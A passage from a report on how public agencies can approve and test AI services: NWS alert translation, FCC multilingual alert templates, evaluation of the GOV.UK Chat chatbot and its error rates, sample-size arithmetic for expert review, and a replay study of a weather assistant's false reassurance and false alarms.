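The project has also had less money and fewer people to work with. Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* reports that LILT's contract expired in March 2025 and that the NWS signed a smaller one about three weeks later, reducing the annual amount from about $1 million to $600,000. Under the new contract, the agency could not start on additional languages before April 2026 and had limited ability to improve its existing models. Workforce cuts are another major challenge, according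 to Smart Cities Dive.

The lapse stopped automatic translation in April 2025. Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025) reports that the agency expected to restore it by 28 April. In MSU Denver's *Lives at risk without translated storm and fire alerts, experts warn*, Erin Roberson, a former NWS meteorologist, predicted that local offices would go back to translating by hand in the meantime, adding work for staff who were already stretched. An agency that relies on an outside model needs a plan for such a lapse. If it stored approved sentences on its own computers, it could still use them when the contract ended.

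The limit on improving the models is a less obvious problem. If a forecaster finds a dangerous error and nobody can retrain the model, the owner has to find another remedy, such as replacing the faulty sentence with an approved one. If no remedy exists, the owner should withdraw the product.

According to Smart Cities Dive, officials from two NWS regional offices told GAO that AI was the only way to provide translations effectively in real time. MeriTalk reports that, in the same audit, NWS officials and stakeholders asked for human review to ensure accuracy. Views also differ elsewhere in the government. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reports that the Justice Department was recommending technology for translation, although the government's guide advises agencies to keep a human translator involved.

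Both groups can be right if human review can happen before a warning is drafted or after it is released. A translator can approve common sentences in the winter, correct the model's work in quiet weeks and read a sample of last night's warnings in the morning. But none of this would catch a new error in tonight's warning, so the people asking for human review would give something up by accepting this arrangement.

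FedScoop describes a compromise in which people review only the translations the system is least certain about. However, confidence is harder to score in translation than in some other uses of AI. The NWS could use a simpler signal, because its software can check whether a sentence came from the store of approved sentences. A warning made up entirely of approved sentences could go out at once. If one sentence were new, the system could release the others immediately and hold that one for a forecaster. A partial release would be safe only if the released sentences still gave the danger, the place, the time and what to do.

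### Template alerts on mobile phones

Wireless Emergency Alerts are short messages that US authorities send to every phone in a danger area. The NWS sends all of its alerts of this kind in English and Spanish, and it does not use AI for the Spanish. Nextgov reports that phone carriers' systems cannot handle some Spanish characters, so the agency worked with other federal bodies on templates that avoid them. A Spanish speaker near a tornado may therefore get approved wording on the phone but an AI translation that no one has read on the website.

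From 12 June 2028, US wireless carriers will have to support alert templates in 13 written languages besides English and in American Sign Language. The Federal Communications Commission set out the details in *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025) and the date in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026). The templates cover 18 kinds of alert, including tornadoes, flash floods, tsunamis and unsafe drinking water. Most of the written templates have blanks for the sending agency, the location, a time (usually when the danger should end) and an optional web link. A few have fewer, such as the earthquake alert, which has blanks only for the agency and the link. A phone will show the alert in its owner's chosen language, followed by the English. The sign-language versions are videos with no blanks.

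The FCC had time to check the wording in ways that nobody can during a storm. It started with the English, changing "flying debris" to "flying objects". It also reworded the advice against going out while the eye of a hurricane passes over, so that the alert no longer mentions the eye and just tells people to stay inside if the wind drops. Professional translators prepared the other written versions, and language teachers and community organisations commented on them. After considering their comments, the FCC revised the templates in seven languages.

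Some errors survived, at least in the text that the FCC published in December 2025. The English alert for hazardous materials advises people evacuating by car to keep their windows closed, but the German version gives this advice to people driving into an evacuation area. The German version also refers only to "your region", with no blanks for the place and time of the release. The English alert about unsafe water warns against ice made from unboiled water. The Haitian Creole version leaves this out, although everyone who commented on the proposed Haitian Creole templates had called them accurate and clear.

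The missing line about ice could make somebody ill, and it would be missing from every such alert in Haitian Creole. But anyone who reads both languages can notice the omission now, long before carriers have to support the templates. If an AI model left out the same line during an emergency, people might not notice until afterwards, if at all.

There is a lot that an authority cannot put into a template:

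- The details that go into the blanks stay in the language in which the sender typed them. The FCC decided that translating them automatically was not yet feasible.
- The severe thunderstorm template has a fixed wind speed of 80 miles per hour. It has no blank for a different speed and does not mention hail.
- There is no general template for ordering people to evacuate or to stay indoors. The FCC feared that an instruction without a reason would cause confusion or panic. State and local governments issue such orders, and GAO found that they sent most of their phone alerts in English only between December 2019 and December 2024.
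- None of the templates has a blank for a closed bridge or an open shelter. The sender can link to a page with this information, but the page may be in English.

Ordinary phone alerts can be at most 360 characters long, according to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026). This limit is partly why authorities have to leave a great deal out of them, even in English.

Fixed wording can also clash with local practice. The City of Berkeley objected to the fire template's instruction to evacuate immediately because an evacuation warning in California means "prepare to evacuate". The FCC disagreed with the city's reading of the state's terms and kept the instruction. It left authorities free not to use a template, but officials who choose not to have no approved translation for that fire.

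### Choosing among the three

| | Message approval | Wording approval | System approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Must exceed the time that review takes on the busiest day | Seconds are enough | Seconds are enough |
| Severity of errors | Suits dangerous errors if reviewers have a high catch rate | Suits dangerous errors if the approved sentences cover what readers need | Suits dangerous errors only if tests show that they are rarer than the owner's limit |
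| Volume | As much as qualified staff can read | Any | Any, but more outputs mean more dangerous errors |
| Variety of wording | Any | Small enough to write down in advance | Any that the tests have covered |

Time and volume are a sensible place to start, because they can rule out message approval however good the reviewers are. The next question is whether experts can write down in advance what the service will need to tell people. System approval is for services where they can't, and it needs the strongest evidence. If that evidence is missing, the owner can narrow the service until another kind of approval becomes possible, or not release it.

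Having experts approve each tornado warning is too slow, especially when one storm system produces many warnings in an hour. But the essential content varies little: there is a tornado, it threatens this place until this time, and people should shelter in this way. Experts should approve those sentences in advance, and software should check the place names against a list of real ones. An automatic translation of the remaining details can follow once it has passed its tests, as long as it does not delay the approved sentences.

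An error in a marine forecast can be dangerous to someone in a small boat, but there are usually hours to check it and only a few forecasts a day. San Juan's forecasters needed 2 to 3 minutes to translate a tropical weather outlook with the AI's help, and a similar check of a marine forecast would be easy to justify. The reviewer should see the draft alongside the weather data or the English forecast, to catch omissions.

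Bozeman reports that the Chinese model translated the "small craft" in a Small Craft Advisory as small pieces of art. An approved translation of the term would prevent that error even when the reviewer is in a hurry. An office with no Chinese-speaking forecaster could publish marine warnings built from approved sentences, and nothing else in Chinese until it has test results for the language.

**A heat-safety leaflet** is a single text that can wait weeks for approval and may be used every summer. In July 2024 the San Francisco Bay Area office posted heat advice in English, Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese, using translations from the NWS programme. AI can save a translator some work, but the agency has no good reason to release the result unread. A specialist in heat and health should approve the advice, and someone fluent in each language should approve the translation. The agency can then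 store the approved sentences for its heat warnings.

An expert's approval does not cover what other companies' software does to the text. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a correct Spanish post from the National Hurricane Center into English, and "storm surge" became "cyclonic dizziness". If an agency posts its own versions in each language together, readers have something reliable to compare with an automatic translation.

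Citizens expect a benefits chatbot to answer within seconds. It may receive thousands of questions a day, and nobody can list them all in advance, so system approval is the only practical option for most answers. However, some of the most dangerous errors concern a few predictable subjects, such as the deadline for challenging a decision. A benefits specialist can write those answers in advance, and the chatbot can insert them without rewording. The chatbot still has to match each question to the right answer, and a citizen who has never heard the official name for an appeal may ask in a way that nobody expected. The owner therefore needs to use real questions to test both the stored answers and those the chatbot writes itself.

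## Testing a chatbot that answers from official guidance

Usually nobody reads a chatbot's answers before citizens receive them, so the decision to release it depends on tests. GOV.UK Chat is a useful case because its developers have published a good deal about their tests. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website, built it with Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation to draw its answers from official guidance. It launched officially in the GOV.UK phone app on 14 May 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

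The developers put the chatbot's accuracy at 90%. Anyone deciding whether to release it would also need to know how much harm the other 10% of answers could do and how many answers the experts had read.

### Fix the scope

Testers first need to know which subjects the chatbot covers and which pages it may use, because a good result on one subject is weak evidence about another. GOV.UK Chat uses about 80,000 pages of guidance on subjects from passports to pensions. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that these pages do not include the manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. The answer to a tax question may therefore be in an official text that the chatbot cannot use, and testers have to decide how the chatbot should respond when that happens.

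Alaska's courts chose a much narrower scope for their chatbot, AVA, which covers only probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property, and uses only the courts' own web pages. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* lists what the chatbot cannot do, such as tell people how to act in their own case, check a completed form or explain another state's law. Testers can use each item to write questions that the chatbot should decline.

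A chatbot needs new tests when it starts drawing on more pages. In October 2025 the Canadian tax agency told a parliamentary committee that its generative chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000 (Canada Revenue Agency, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025). Good scores on the original 6,000 would be weak evidence of how well it answers from the added pages. The old questions would also need retesting, because the search could pick a wrong page from three times as many.

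### Collect real questions

Experts who write test questions tend to use the official terms and include every relevant fact, while citizens often do neither. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British group that campaigns on tax for people on low incomes, describes its test of GOV.UK Chat in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). One question was whether a pensioner had to "give you back my heating payment". The official name is the winter fuel payment, and the answer depends on income, which the question did not mention.

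Helpline transcripts, website searches and feedback forms are good sources of the wording people actually use. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) has run three trials of a federal chatbot called AI Answers. It already had a feedback tool that collects over 3,000 entries a day from people using government web pages.

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 question-and-answer pairs from GOV.UK pages. The model wrote for imagined people of different ages, incomes, regions and levels of education, and copied the style of questions on public forums, mainly Reddit. The benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, covers all 16 subject areas on the GOV.UK home page, so it can help an agency find subjects on which a model is weak.

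The dataset is less useful for estimating how often citizens would get a bad answer. The researchers generated nine pairs per page, regardless of how many people need that page, and every question started from a page that answers it, whereas real people also ask questions that no page answers. The researchers kept one part of the dataset private. Any agency should do the same, because developers can tune a chatbot to questions they have already seen.

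### Have experts write the reference answers

A reference answer needs to be correct, and a citizen needs to be able to follow it. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that HMRC specialists scored the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers, and that the team compared the answers with examples by content designers, the people who write GOV.UK's guidance. A public record of the system from October 2025, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, confirms that the developers have sets of questions paired with an "ideal answer". They had not published these sets, so outsiders could not check whether the questions were hard or the ideal answers were right.

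In CitizenQuery-UK, a language model also wrote the reference answers, and three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs. That may be good enough for comparing models, but it is not enough for a sign-off, because a mistake in a reference answer can make testers penalise a correct answer or pass a dangerous one.

Experts should write the reference answers directly from the rules, then check that the official page agrees. During the Canadian trials, the employment department discovered that its pages had outdated instructions for submitting forms. Testers who relied on those pages would have marked a chatbot correct for repeating the outdated instructions. Each reference answer also needs a date, because rules change. Majithia and colleagues expected their answers to start going out of date almost as soon as they released them.

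### Score accuracy, completeness and severity

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging each version of the chatbot:

- Groundedness: answers strictly follow the GOV.UK passages that the search found.
- Relevance and answer rate: answers address the question, and the chatbot handles questions outside its scope correctly.
- Factual accuracy: every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
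- Factual completeness: answers include all the necessary details.
- Reliability: performance and answers are consistent.
- Reputational safety: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

Separate scores help developers find the cause of an error. If the search finds the page for the wrong benefit and Claude summarises it accurately, the answer is grounded but useless, and a better model would not help. None of the six criteria measures harm to the person who asked. Reputational safety comes closest, but a rude answer can embarrass a government without hurting anyone, and a citizen who is given the wrong deadline can lose thousands of pounds without the news reporting it.

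Experts cannot reread thousands of answers after every change to the system, so the developers also use a language model as a judge. Majithia and colleagues explain how their version of this works. One model splits the chatbot's answer into single claims and the reference answer into single facts. It then checks whether the reference answer supports each claim, which gives a score between 0 and 1:

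precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer (at most 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer has five facts and the chatbot makes eight claims, four of them supported. Precision is 50%, recall is 80% and the combined score is about 0.62. The score would be the same whether the missing fact was the deadline for an appeal or the office's opening hours, so it cannot replace a judgement about how serious an error is.

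The researchers scored 11 general-purpose models without giving them the GOV.UK pages, so the results describe what people might get from an ordinary AI assistant. Newer models may do better. In the main test, Claude-4.5-Haiku had the highest average, 0.87. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored about 0.96 or more, but its average was 0.81, so a minority must have scored very low. The Open Data Institute, where several of the researchers work, describes one model that gave a false eligibility rule for Guardian's Allowance. Carers who believed it might never claim this benefit, which is for people raising a child whose parents have died.

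The judge was a small model that was also one of the 11 being tested. Its verdicts agreed well with people's on a sample, but some scores look generous. Claude-4.5-Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference answers had facts. To give it an average score of 0.87, the judge must have counted roughly three-quarters of its claims as supported, which is more than the number of facts available to support them. Either many claims repeated each other or the judge was lenient. An agency that uses an automated judge should have experts rescore a sample of its verdicts.

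The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Experts and automated tools both contributed to these figures. Assessors called an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers judged inaccurate covered only part of the question.

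The 10% therefore includes harmless gaps, false statements and dangerous omissions. The developers' accounts do not break down the errors by severity or subject. They also omit the number of answers behind the 90% figure and how the experts' scores compared with the software's.

The definition of "accurate" can change the result a lot. In the second Canadian trial, experts rated 95% of 994 answers as accurate, but only 80.5% as "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. The 95% score doesn't show that the Canadian chatbot is better than GOV.UK Chat, which scored 90%, because the British definition of accuracy may be closer to "golden".

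### What the other 10% could include

LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat a series of common tax questions in May 2026, and the chatbot answered some well. For example, when asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, it gave the correct £10,000 threshold and added that the person might still need to file for other reasons.

It also wrongly said that no capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due even though no money changes hands. On a second home that had gained £100,000 in value, the bill could exceed £10,000. This is a dangerous error on the severity scale set out earlier.

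The chatbot's answer about the heating payment began by saying that a person with a £33,000 pension did not need to repay it. That is right if they have no other income, but the charge applies once total taxable income passes £35,000. The chatbot then suggested checking this and linked to the correct page. The error would cost a reader a few hundred pounds at most, so for most people it is misleading rather than dangerous.

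The launch announcement stated that GOV.UK Chat "does not attempt to provide advice", but someone who asks whether they must repay money and sees "No" will probably treat that answer as advice. LITRG worried that readers would stop after the first line. Testers should therefore score the first sentence by itself as well as the whole answer.

LITRG thought that accuracy on tax was below 90%, though it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax. Its test cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that the chatbot made at least one dangerous error after months of testing, on a subject that was among the most popular with users. LITRG also tested the chatbot from outside the government. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the chatbot's assessment included "independent evaluation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*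 (2026). But in their account of how they judged answers, the developers name only content designers and specialists from their organisation and other departments.

Now suppose that the chatbot gives 100,000 answers. LITRG reports that the government's helplines receive more calls than that each day. At 90% accuracy, 10,000 answers are inaccurate, and the harm depends on how many of those are dangerous:

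| Share of inaccurate answers that are dangerous | Dangerous answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.05% |
| 5% | 500 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2% |

In the benefits example earlier in the report, at most 0.05% of answers could contain dangerous errors. If 5% of the chatbot's inaccurate answers are dangerous, its rate of dangerous errors is ten times that limit. A chatbot that was only 85% accurate would meet the limit if, out of 100,000 answers, no more than 50 of the 15,000 inaccurate ones were dangerous.

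When testers find an error, GOV.UK Chat's developers look for improvements that work across all subjects. They avoid fixes aimed at particular questions because the chatbot covers so many subjects. The Canadian team was more flexible, and when the government announced its 2025 budget, it added special instructions on the budget within an hour. General improvements are the better policy for most errors, but they may take months. For the few subjects where mistakes could cause serious harm, the stored answers described earlier would protect people sooner.

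### Test refusals and misuse

A chatbot can fail by answering a question it should decline or by declining one it should answer. GOV.UK Chat sorts each question by type before answering. Automatic checks, called guardrails, block inappropriate questions and examine each answer before the user sees it. In the latest published figures, the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure refers only to questions it answered, about 79% of questions within its scope received an accurate answer.

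Developers can raise accuracy by making the chatbot decline more of the difficult questions, so the owner should set a minimum accuracy and a maximum refusal rate together. A refusal does little harm if it sends the person to the right page or phone number.

General-purpose models rarely decline to answer. In the main CitizenQuery-UK test, none of the 11 models declined more than 1.4% of the time. All the questions had answers, so the low rate is not a fault in itself, but it means the models almost never declined when they would otherwise have given a wrong answer.

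Sometimes the chatbot should ask the user a clarifying question. For the heating payment, it could have asked whether the pensioner had other income. GOV.UK Chat can now ask for clarification when a user's question is ambiguous. But in Canada, some people did not reply to the chatbot's questions, apparently because they had not scrolled far enough to see them. So whatever the chatbot writes before its question must be safe even if the person reads nothing else.

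During the two pilots, the developers counted 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and none succeeded. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, also attacked the system before release. It found the chatbot resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee every attack would fail.

This is good evidence about deliberate misuse but almost none about ordinary mistakes. Someone who tricks a chatbot into an absurd answer knows not to rely on it, unlike the person giving a house to their sister. Testers should also ask innocent questions about things that are illegal. New York's MyCity chatbot got questions of this type wrong.

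Showing answers sooner can weaken these protections. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and its developers are considering showing the start of an answer while Claude writes the rest. They say they would have to redesign some of the guardrails first. Otherwise, a reader might see "No" and close the app before the checks had finished.

### Run a limited pilot

A pilot is a small release, so it needs sign-off and a limit on the harm it can do. The developers capped the app pilot at 2,000 users and four weeks, then removed access.

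| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers the team reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |

If 0.5% of answers were dangerous, the app pilot would have produced about a dozen dangerous answers and the web pilot about a hundred, which is a lot for an experiment. An agency could reduce that number by starting with a few hundred users and adding more only after experts have read the first answers.

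The chatbot was available to users of the GOV.UK app from 26 March 2026, without publicity. By the official launch seven weeks later, in May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. This was a sensible way to watch the system in normal use, but the decision that mattered for safety came before users first had access on 26 March.

A pilot can also show whether people check the answers. Under "human review", the October 2025 record says that users can see the source pages and are encouraged to verify the answer there, which makes the citizen the only reviewer. The Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some early users thought answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and some thought they would be able to spot any mistakes. The developers responded by explaining the risks to new users. But someone who needed to ask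 the capital gains question would probably not have known enough to spot the error in the answer.

General trust in AI is also high. *Large Language Models in the UK*, a survey published in September 2026, reports that 70.8% of respondents trust language models at least somewhat for information about public services. Warnings alone may not change this trust. The developers ran 99 remote usability tests in which people completed timed tasks. In a test like this, with invented circumstances, researchers could show participants a wrong answer and count how many opened the official page and noticed the error.

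User satisfaction is a poor substitute for such a test because people are likely to be satisfied with a wrong answer if it is good news, such as being told they owe no tax. In a survey of app users, 73% found GOV.UK Chat useful, but the study analysed only 45 responses.

### How many answers experts must read

Suppose that experts read n answers and find no dangerous errors. The true rate, p, may still be above zero because they may have been lucky. The chance that any one answer is free of dangerous errors is 1 − p, so if the answers are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such luck would have a probability of only 5%:

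(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for n gives the number of clean answers needed to support a given limit:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Claimed rate of dangerous errors | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.5% | 598 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.05% | 5,990 |

The required sample size is approximately 3 divided by the rate. The sample needs to be larger if experts expect to find an error. To support a rate below 1% with one dangerous error, they need 473 answers. The owner should set the sample size and the allowed number of errors in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if the team can keep adding answers until the result looks good.

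GOV.UK Chat's developers reviewed 1,338 answers from the app pilot. If specialists had assessed the severity of any errors in all of them and found nothing dangerous, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers would have been about 0.22%. That would have been useful evidence, but not enough to show that the rate was below 0.05%.

The Alaskan team started with 91 questions about probate but found them too time-consuming to run and score. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that the team cut the list to 16, while the podcast page Court Leader's Advantage (2026) gives 15. Error-free answers to all 91 questions would support an error rate below about 3.2%, compared with only below 17% for 16 questions. The team chose the shorter list to include questions that the chatbot, AVA, had got wrong, complicated questions and common ones. This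 list is useful for checking that an update has not brought back old errors, but it cannot show that dangerous errors are rare.

The formula also depends on how the team chooses and scores the answers:

- The questions should be a random sample of real ones. If 299 questions are rewordings of 30, they provide much less evidence than 299 separate questions.
- The result covers the whole mix of subjects. If the owner wants to show that the rate is below 1% for tax and for benefits separately, each needs its own 299 clean answers.
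- Experts must notice the dangerous errors. If they miss half, they need 598 clean answers instead of 299.
- A new model or a major change to the search calls for a new sample.

At ten minutes per answer, scoring 299 answers takes about 50 hours and scoring 5,990 takes about 1,000. Most agencies could spare 50 hours. An agency that cannot spare 1,000 has to accept a higher limit or narrow the service, for example by using approved answers for the most dangerous subjects.

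### Perfection, the web page or the helpline

Stacey Marz, who runs Alaska's court administration, told NBC News that for a project like AVA "we need to be 100% accurate". No finite test can prove that a chatbot is always accurate. The project was supposed to take three months but took more than fifteen, partly because the chatbot invented answers. An early version suggested that people look for legal help through the alumni network of an Alaska law school, but the state has no law school.

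The courts had wanted AVA to match the staff who help the public in person, but Marz said they were not confident that it could. It came out in January 2026 with a more modest aim. The original standard was impossible, but the delay was reasonable because a wrong answer could harm a family or an estate, and people lost little by waiting when the courts' probate guidance was already online.

Comparing a chatbot with an official web page is difficult because, although the page is usually right, a reader has to find it, understand it and work out which parts apply. Early research on GOV.UK Chat found it faster and easier than browsing the website, and comparable to using the site's search. Those findings concern convenience; to compare accuracy, researchers would have to give the same problems to two groups, one using the chatbot and the other using the website, and count how many people in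 each reached the right decision.

Many people no longer reach the page. In *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, Broome (2026) quotes two officials at the Department for Business and Trade describing a Google search about the cost of setting up a charity. The AI summary gave fees of £40 by post or £13 online. GOV.UK had the correct fees for incorporating a company, £124 and £100. If the government withholds its own chatbot, some people will rely on summaries like this one. GOV.UK Chat's developers report that it scores higher on government questions than widely used AI assistants. This supports release, though again the comparison does not cover how serious the errors are.

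The most detailed evidence on human helplines comes from Canada. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 calls to the tax agency between February and May 2025 and asked general questions. They also scored a sample of recorded calls from the public:

| Subject | Accurate answers to auditors' calls | Accurate answers to general questions in recorded calls |
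|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% |

The gap between the columns is large, perhaps because the auditors asked harder questions than the public does. Reporting only one column could make almost any chatbot look good or bad. The agency's own evaluators were also too generous. In one sample, they rated every business tax call accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of the calls accurate and only 50% complete.

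The auditors also asked the agency's older chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions, and it got two right. Other publicly available AI tools got five right. Six questions are far too few for a firm comparison. With five of six correct, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

A fair comparison also has to count the people who never reached an agent. Canadian callers waited an average of 31 minutes for an agent in 2024–25, and only about a third of calls reached one. A chatbot that answers immediately could help many of the callers who don't get through, even if it is no more accurate than an agent.

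But poor human accuracy is a reason to improve the helpline and should not set the standard for the chatbot. Beating 17% would still allow many dangerous errors. A chatbot may also repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks a similar question, while a different helpline agent might get it right. The chatbot's rate of dangerous errors should therefore not exceed the helpline's, and the owner should set a lower limit wherever the chatbot can reasonably meet it.

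An agency can measure that rate with the experts it already needs to test the chatbot. They would put the same few hundred real questions to the chatbot and the helpline, remove anything from the answers that reveals which one gave them, and classify every error by severity.

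## Testing generated forecasts, translations and warning advice

The right answer to "Is there any danger near me?" can change within minutes, so testers have to save the weather data and official alerts from a given moment, run the service on the saved data, and compare its output with what was true at the time.

### Replaying real alerts

Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, ran a replay test of this kind on Stormwise, an assistant he had built to help people prepare for severe weather. The idea came from a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, when he was comparing Stormwise with a version that had no access to official alerts. That version reported that there were no alerts, although the NWS had issued two.

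When someone asks about a place, Stormwise fetches the current weather and any active NWS alerts. It sends them to Claude with a prompt (the developer's instructions on how to answer). Claude returns the main concern, a severity rating from "none" to "extreme", and a list of things to do. Claude receives only an alert's headline details, such as the type of event and the area, and not the NWS's full text or safety instructions.

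Between 19 and 23 October 2026, Fadurudeen's software checked 67 cities every ten minutes and saved the alerts. From these records he built 117 cases: 69 with an active alert, 32 in American cities with no alert, and 16 in foreign cities that the NWS does not cover. He ran every case through five versions of the system:

- **Full system:** Claude saw the alerts and the normal prompt, which includes an instruction to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency.
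- **Alerts, neutral prompt:** Claude saw the same alerts, but with a plainer prompt that lacked this instruction.
- **No alerts, neutral prompt:** Claude saw the plainer prompt and the current weather only.
- **No alerts, told to disclose:** The prompt also told Claude to say that it could not see live alerts and to refer people to official sources.
- **Bare question:** Claude saw only "What should I do to prepare in" followed by the name of the place.

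Fadurudeen then read all 342 responses to the cases that had an active alert, with the version names hidden. He counted a response as false reassurance if it denied the alert or the danger.

| Version | False reassurance | Some alarm on quiet cases | "Moderate" alarm or higher on quiet cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
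| No alerts, neutral prompt | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to disclose | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Bare question | 0 of 69 | not measured | not measured |

The bare question produced no false reassurance because Claude gave no advice. In all 69 cases it asked what the person was preparing for.

Without alerts, 38% of the responses to a neutral prompt gave false reassurance. They described calm conditions or no immediate threat, which a worried reader would probably take to mean that there was no alert, although none of them explicitly said so.

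There was no sign that the instruction to disclose helped. Only 12 of the 69 responses disclosed that Claude could not see alerts, and 31 still described a calm situation, compared with 26 without the instruction. That difference could easily be chance. If an alert feed breaks, it would be safer to have ordinary software detect the failure and show a fixed message approved by an expert than to rely on an added line in the prompt.

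The full system's score of 0 out of 66 is encouraging, but by the formula in the previous section it only supports a rate below about 4.4%. Seven of its responses also played down the alert or dealt with the wrong hazard. An expert would have to judge how serious those seven were before anyone approved the system.

The full system also returned nothing in three of the 69 alert cases, one in Phoenix and two in Los Angeles. Replays suggest that these answers hit the system's length limit, because similar answers used almost all of it. Complicated emergencies are likely to need the longest answers, so a limit that is usually high enough could be too low for them.

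### Quiet days

Given the alerts and a neutral prompt, Claude raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 quiet cases, rating 27 "minor" and one "moderate". The false alarm rate is therefore 87.5% if "minor" ratings count as alarms and 3.1% if they don't. The accountable owner should decide whether they count before the test. A "minor" rating with sensible advice about rain may be harmless, while a "moderate" one could make somebody cancel a journey unnecessarily.

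Fadurudeen also tested how much of the difference came from the instruction about days with no alerts. Adding that one sentence to the neutral prompt cut alarms on quiet cases from 28 to 10, but removing it from the full system's prompt raised them only from 0 to 1. Something else in the full prompt must also prevent false alarms, but he has not identified it. A developer could unknowingly remove it while tidying the prompt, so every change to a prompt calls for another test on quiet days.

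### Test alerts that looked real

An early version of the dataset included ten tsunami warnings, all of them tests. The NWS regularly broadcasts test messages with their status set to "Test", and Fadurudeen's software had saved them along with real alerts. He noticed only because one of Claude's responses correctly treated an alert as a test. He removed the tests from the study, but Stormwise did not check the status either, so it could have presented a test to a user as a real warning.

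An automated system has sent the public a false warning without using a language model. In February 2018, the private forecaster AccuWeather sent a routine National Weather Service (NWS) test as a tsunami warning to people's phones along the East Coast and the Gulf of Mexico and in the Caribbean, according to CBS News' *AccuWeather Blames National Weather Service For Bogus Tsunami Warning*. The header contained the word "TEST", but AccuWeather's computers relied on codes in the message, and no person read it first. The company said that the NWS had used the wrong codes, which the NWS denied.

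In WHYY's *False alarms highlight weaknesses in national alert system*, a systems analyst at Iowa State University said the message was coded as a test but reused a tracking number from an earlier tsunami warning, which probably caused AccuWeather's computers to misread it. Testers should therefore try a service on messages whose labels contradict each other as well as on correctly labelled test alerts, and the owner should decide beforehand whether the service holds the contradictory messages for a person to check.

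### Why the automatic check could not support approval

Fadurudeen had first tried to find false reassurance with software that searched the responses for certain patterns of words. The software found only 4 (7%) of the 57 cases he later found by reading, and it wrongly flagged 17 other responses.

Suppose an agency ran this check on 299 answers and found no errors. Because the check misses 93% of errors, the agency could claim only that the error rate is below about 14%. If experts had read the same answers and found no errors, it could claim a rate below 1%.

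The automatic check missed more errors in some versions than in others, so a larger sample would not solve the problem. It put the rate of false reassurance at 21.7% without the instruction to disclose and 5.8% with it, so the instruction appeared to cut false reassurance by almost three-quarters. Fadurudeen's own reading put the rates at 37.7% without the instruction and 44.9% with it. An official who saw only the automatic figures might have approved a safeguard that did not reduce false reassurance.

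Experts should first check the software against their own labels, as they would with an automated judge. If it finds nearly all the dangerous errors in every version of the service, they can use it to help decide what to read first.

### How far the replay results go

The main weakness is that one person, Fadurudeen, built the system, labelled the responses and wrote the categories. On his first pass, he marked 6 of the full system's 66 responses as false reassurance. He then decided that these six had acknowledged the alert and did not fit his definition, so he wrote more detailed categories and relabelled every response, which reduced the count to zero. He reports all of this, and the new categories are reasonable, but a second rater with no stake in the result might have disagreed with him about some of the six.

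The study used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in one week of October. The computer that collected the alerts was in sleep mode 77% of the time, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. None of the alerts had the NWS's highest severity rating, "extreme", and almost none were for tornadoes, hurricanes, heat or wildfires. The 69 alert cases came from 59 independent weather events. Fadurudeen did not score whether the advice itself was correct.

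The difference between having alerts and not having them is too large for these weaknesses to explain. Nobody should release a warning assistant that cannot see official alerts. The evidence that the full system is safe is much weaker, and for tornadoes there is almost none. The model calls cost about $7 in total, so an agency could afford to repeat the test with far more cases, though most of the expense would be the experts' time.

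### Scoring a forecast by its words

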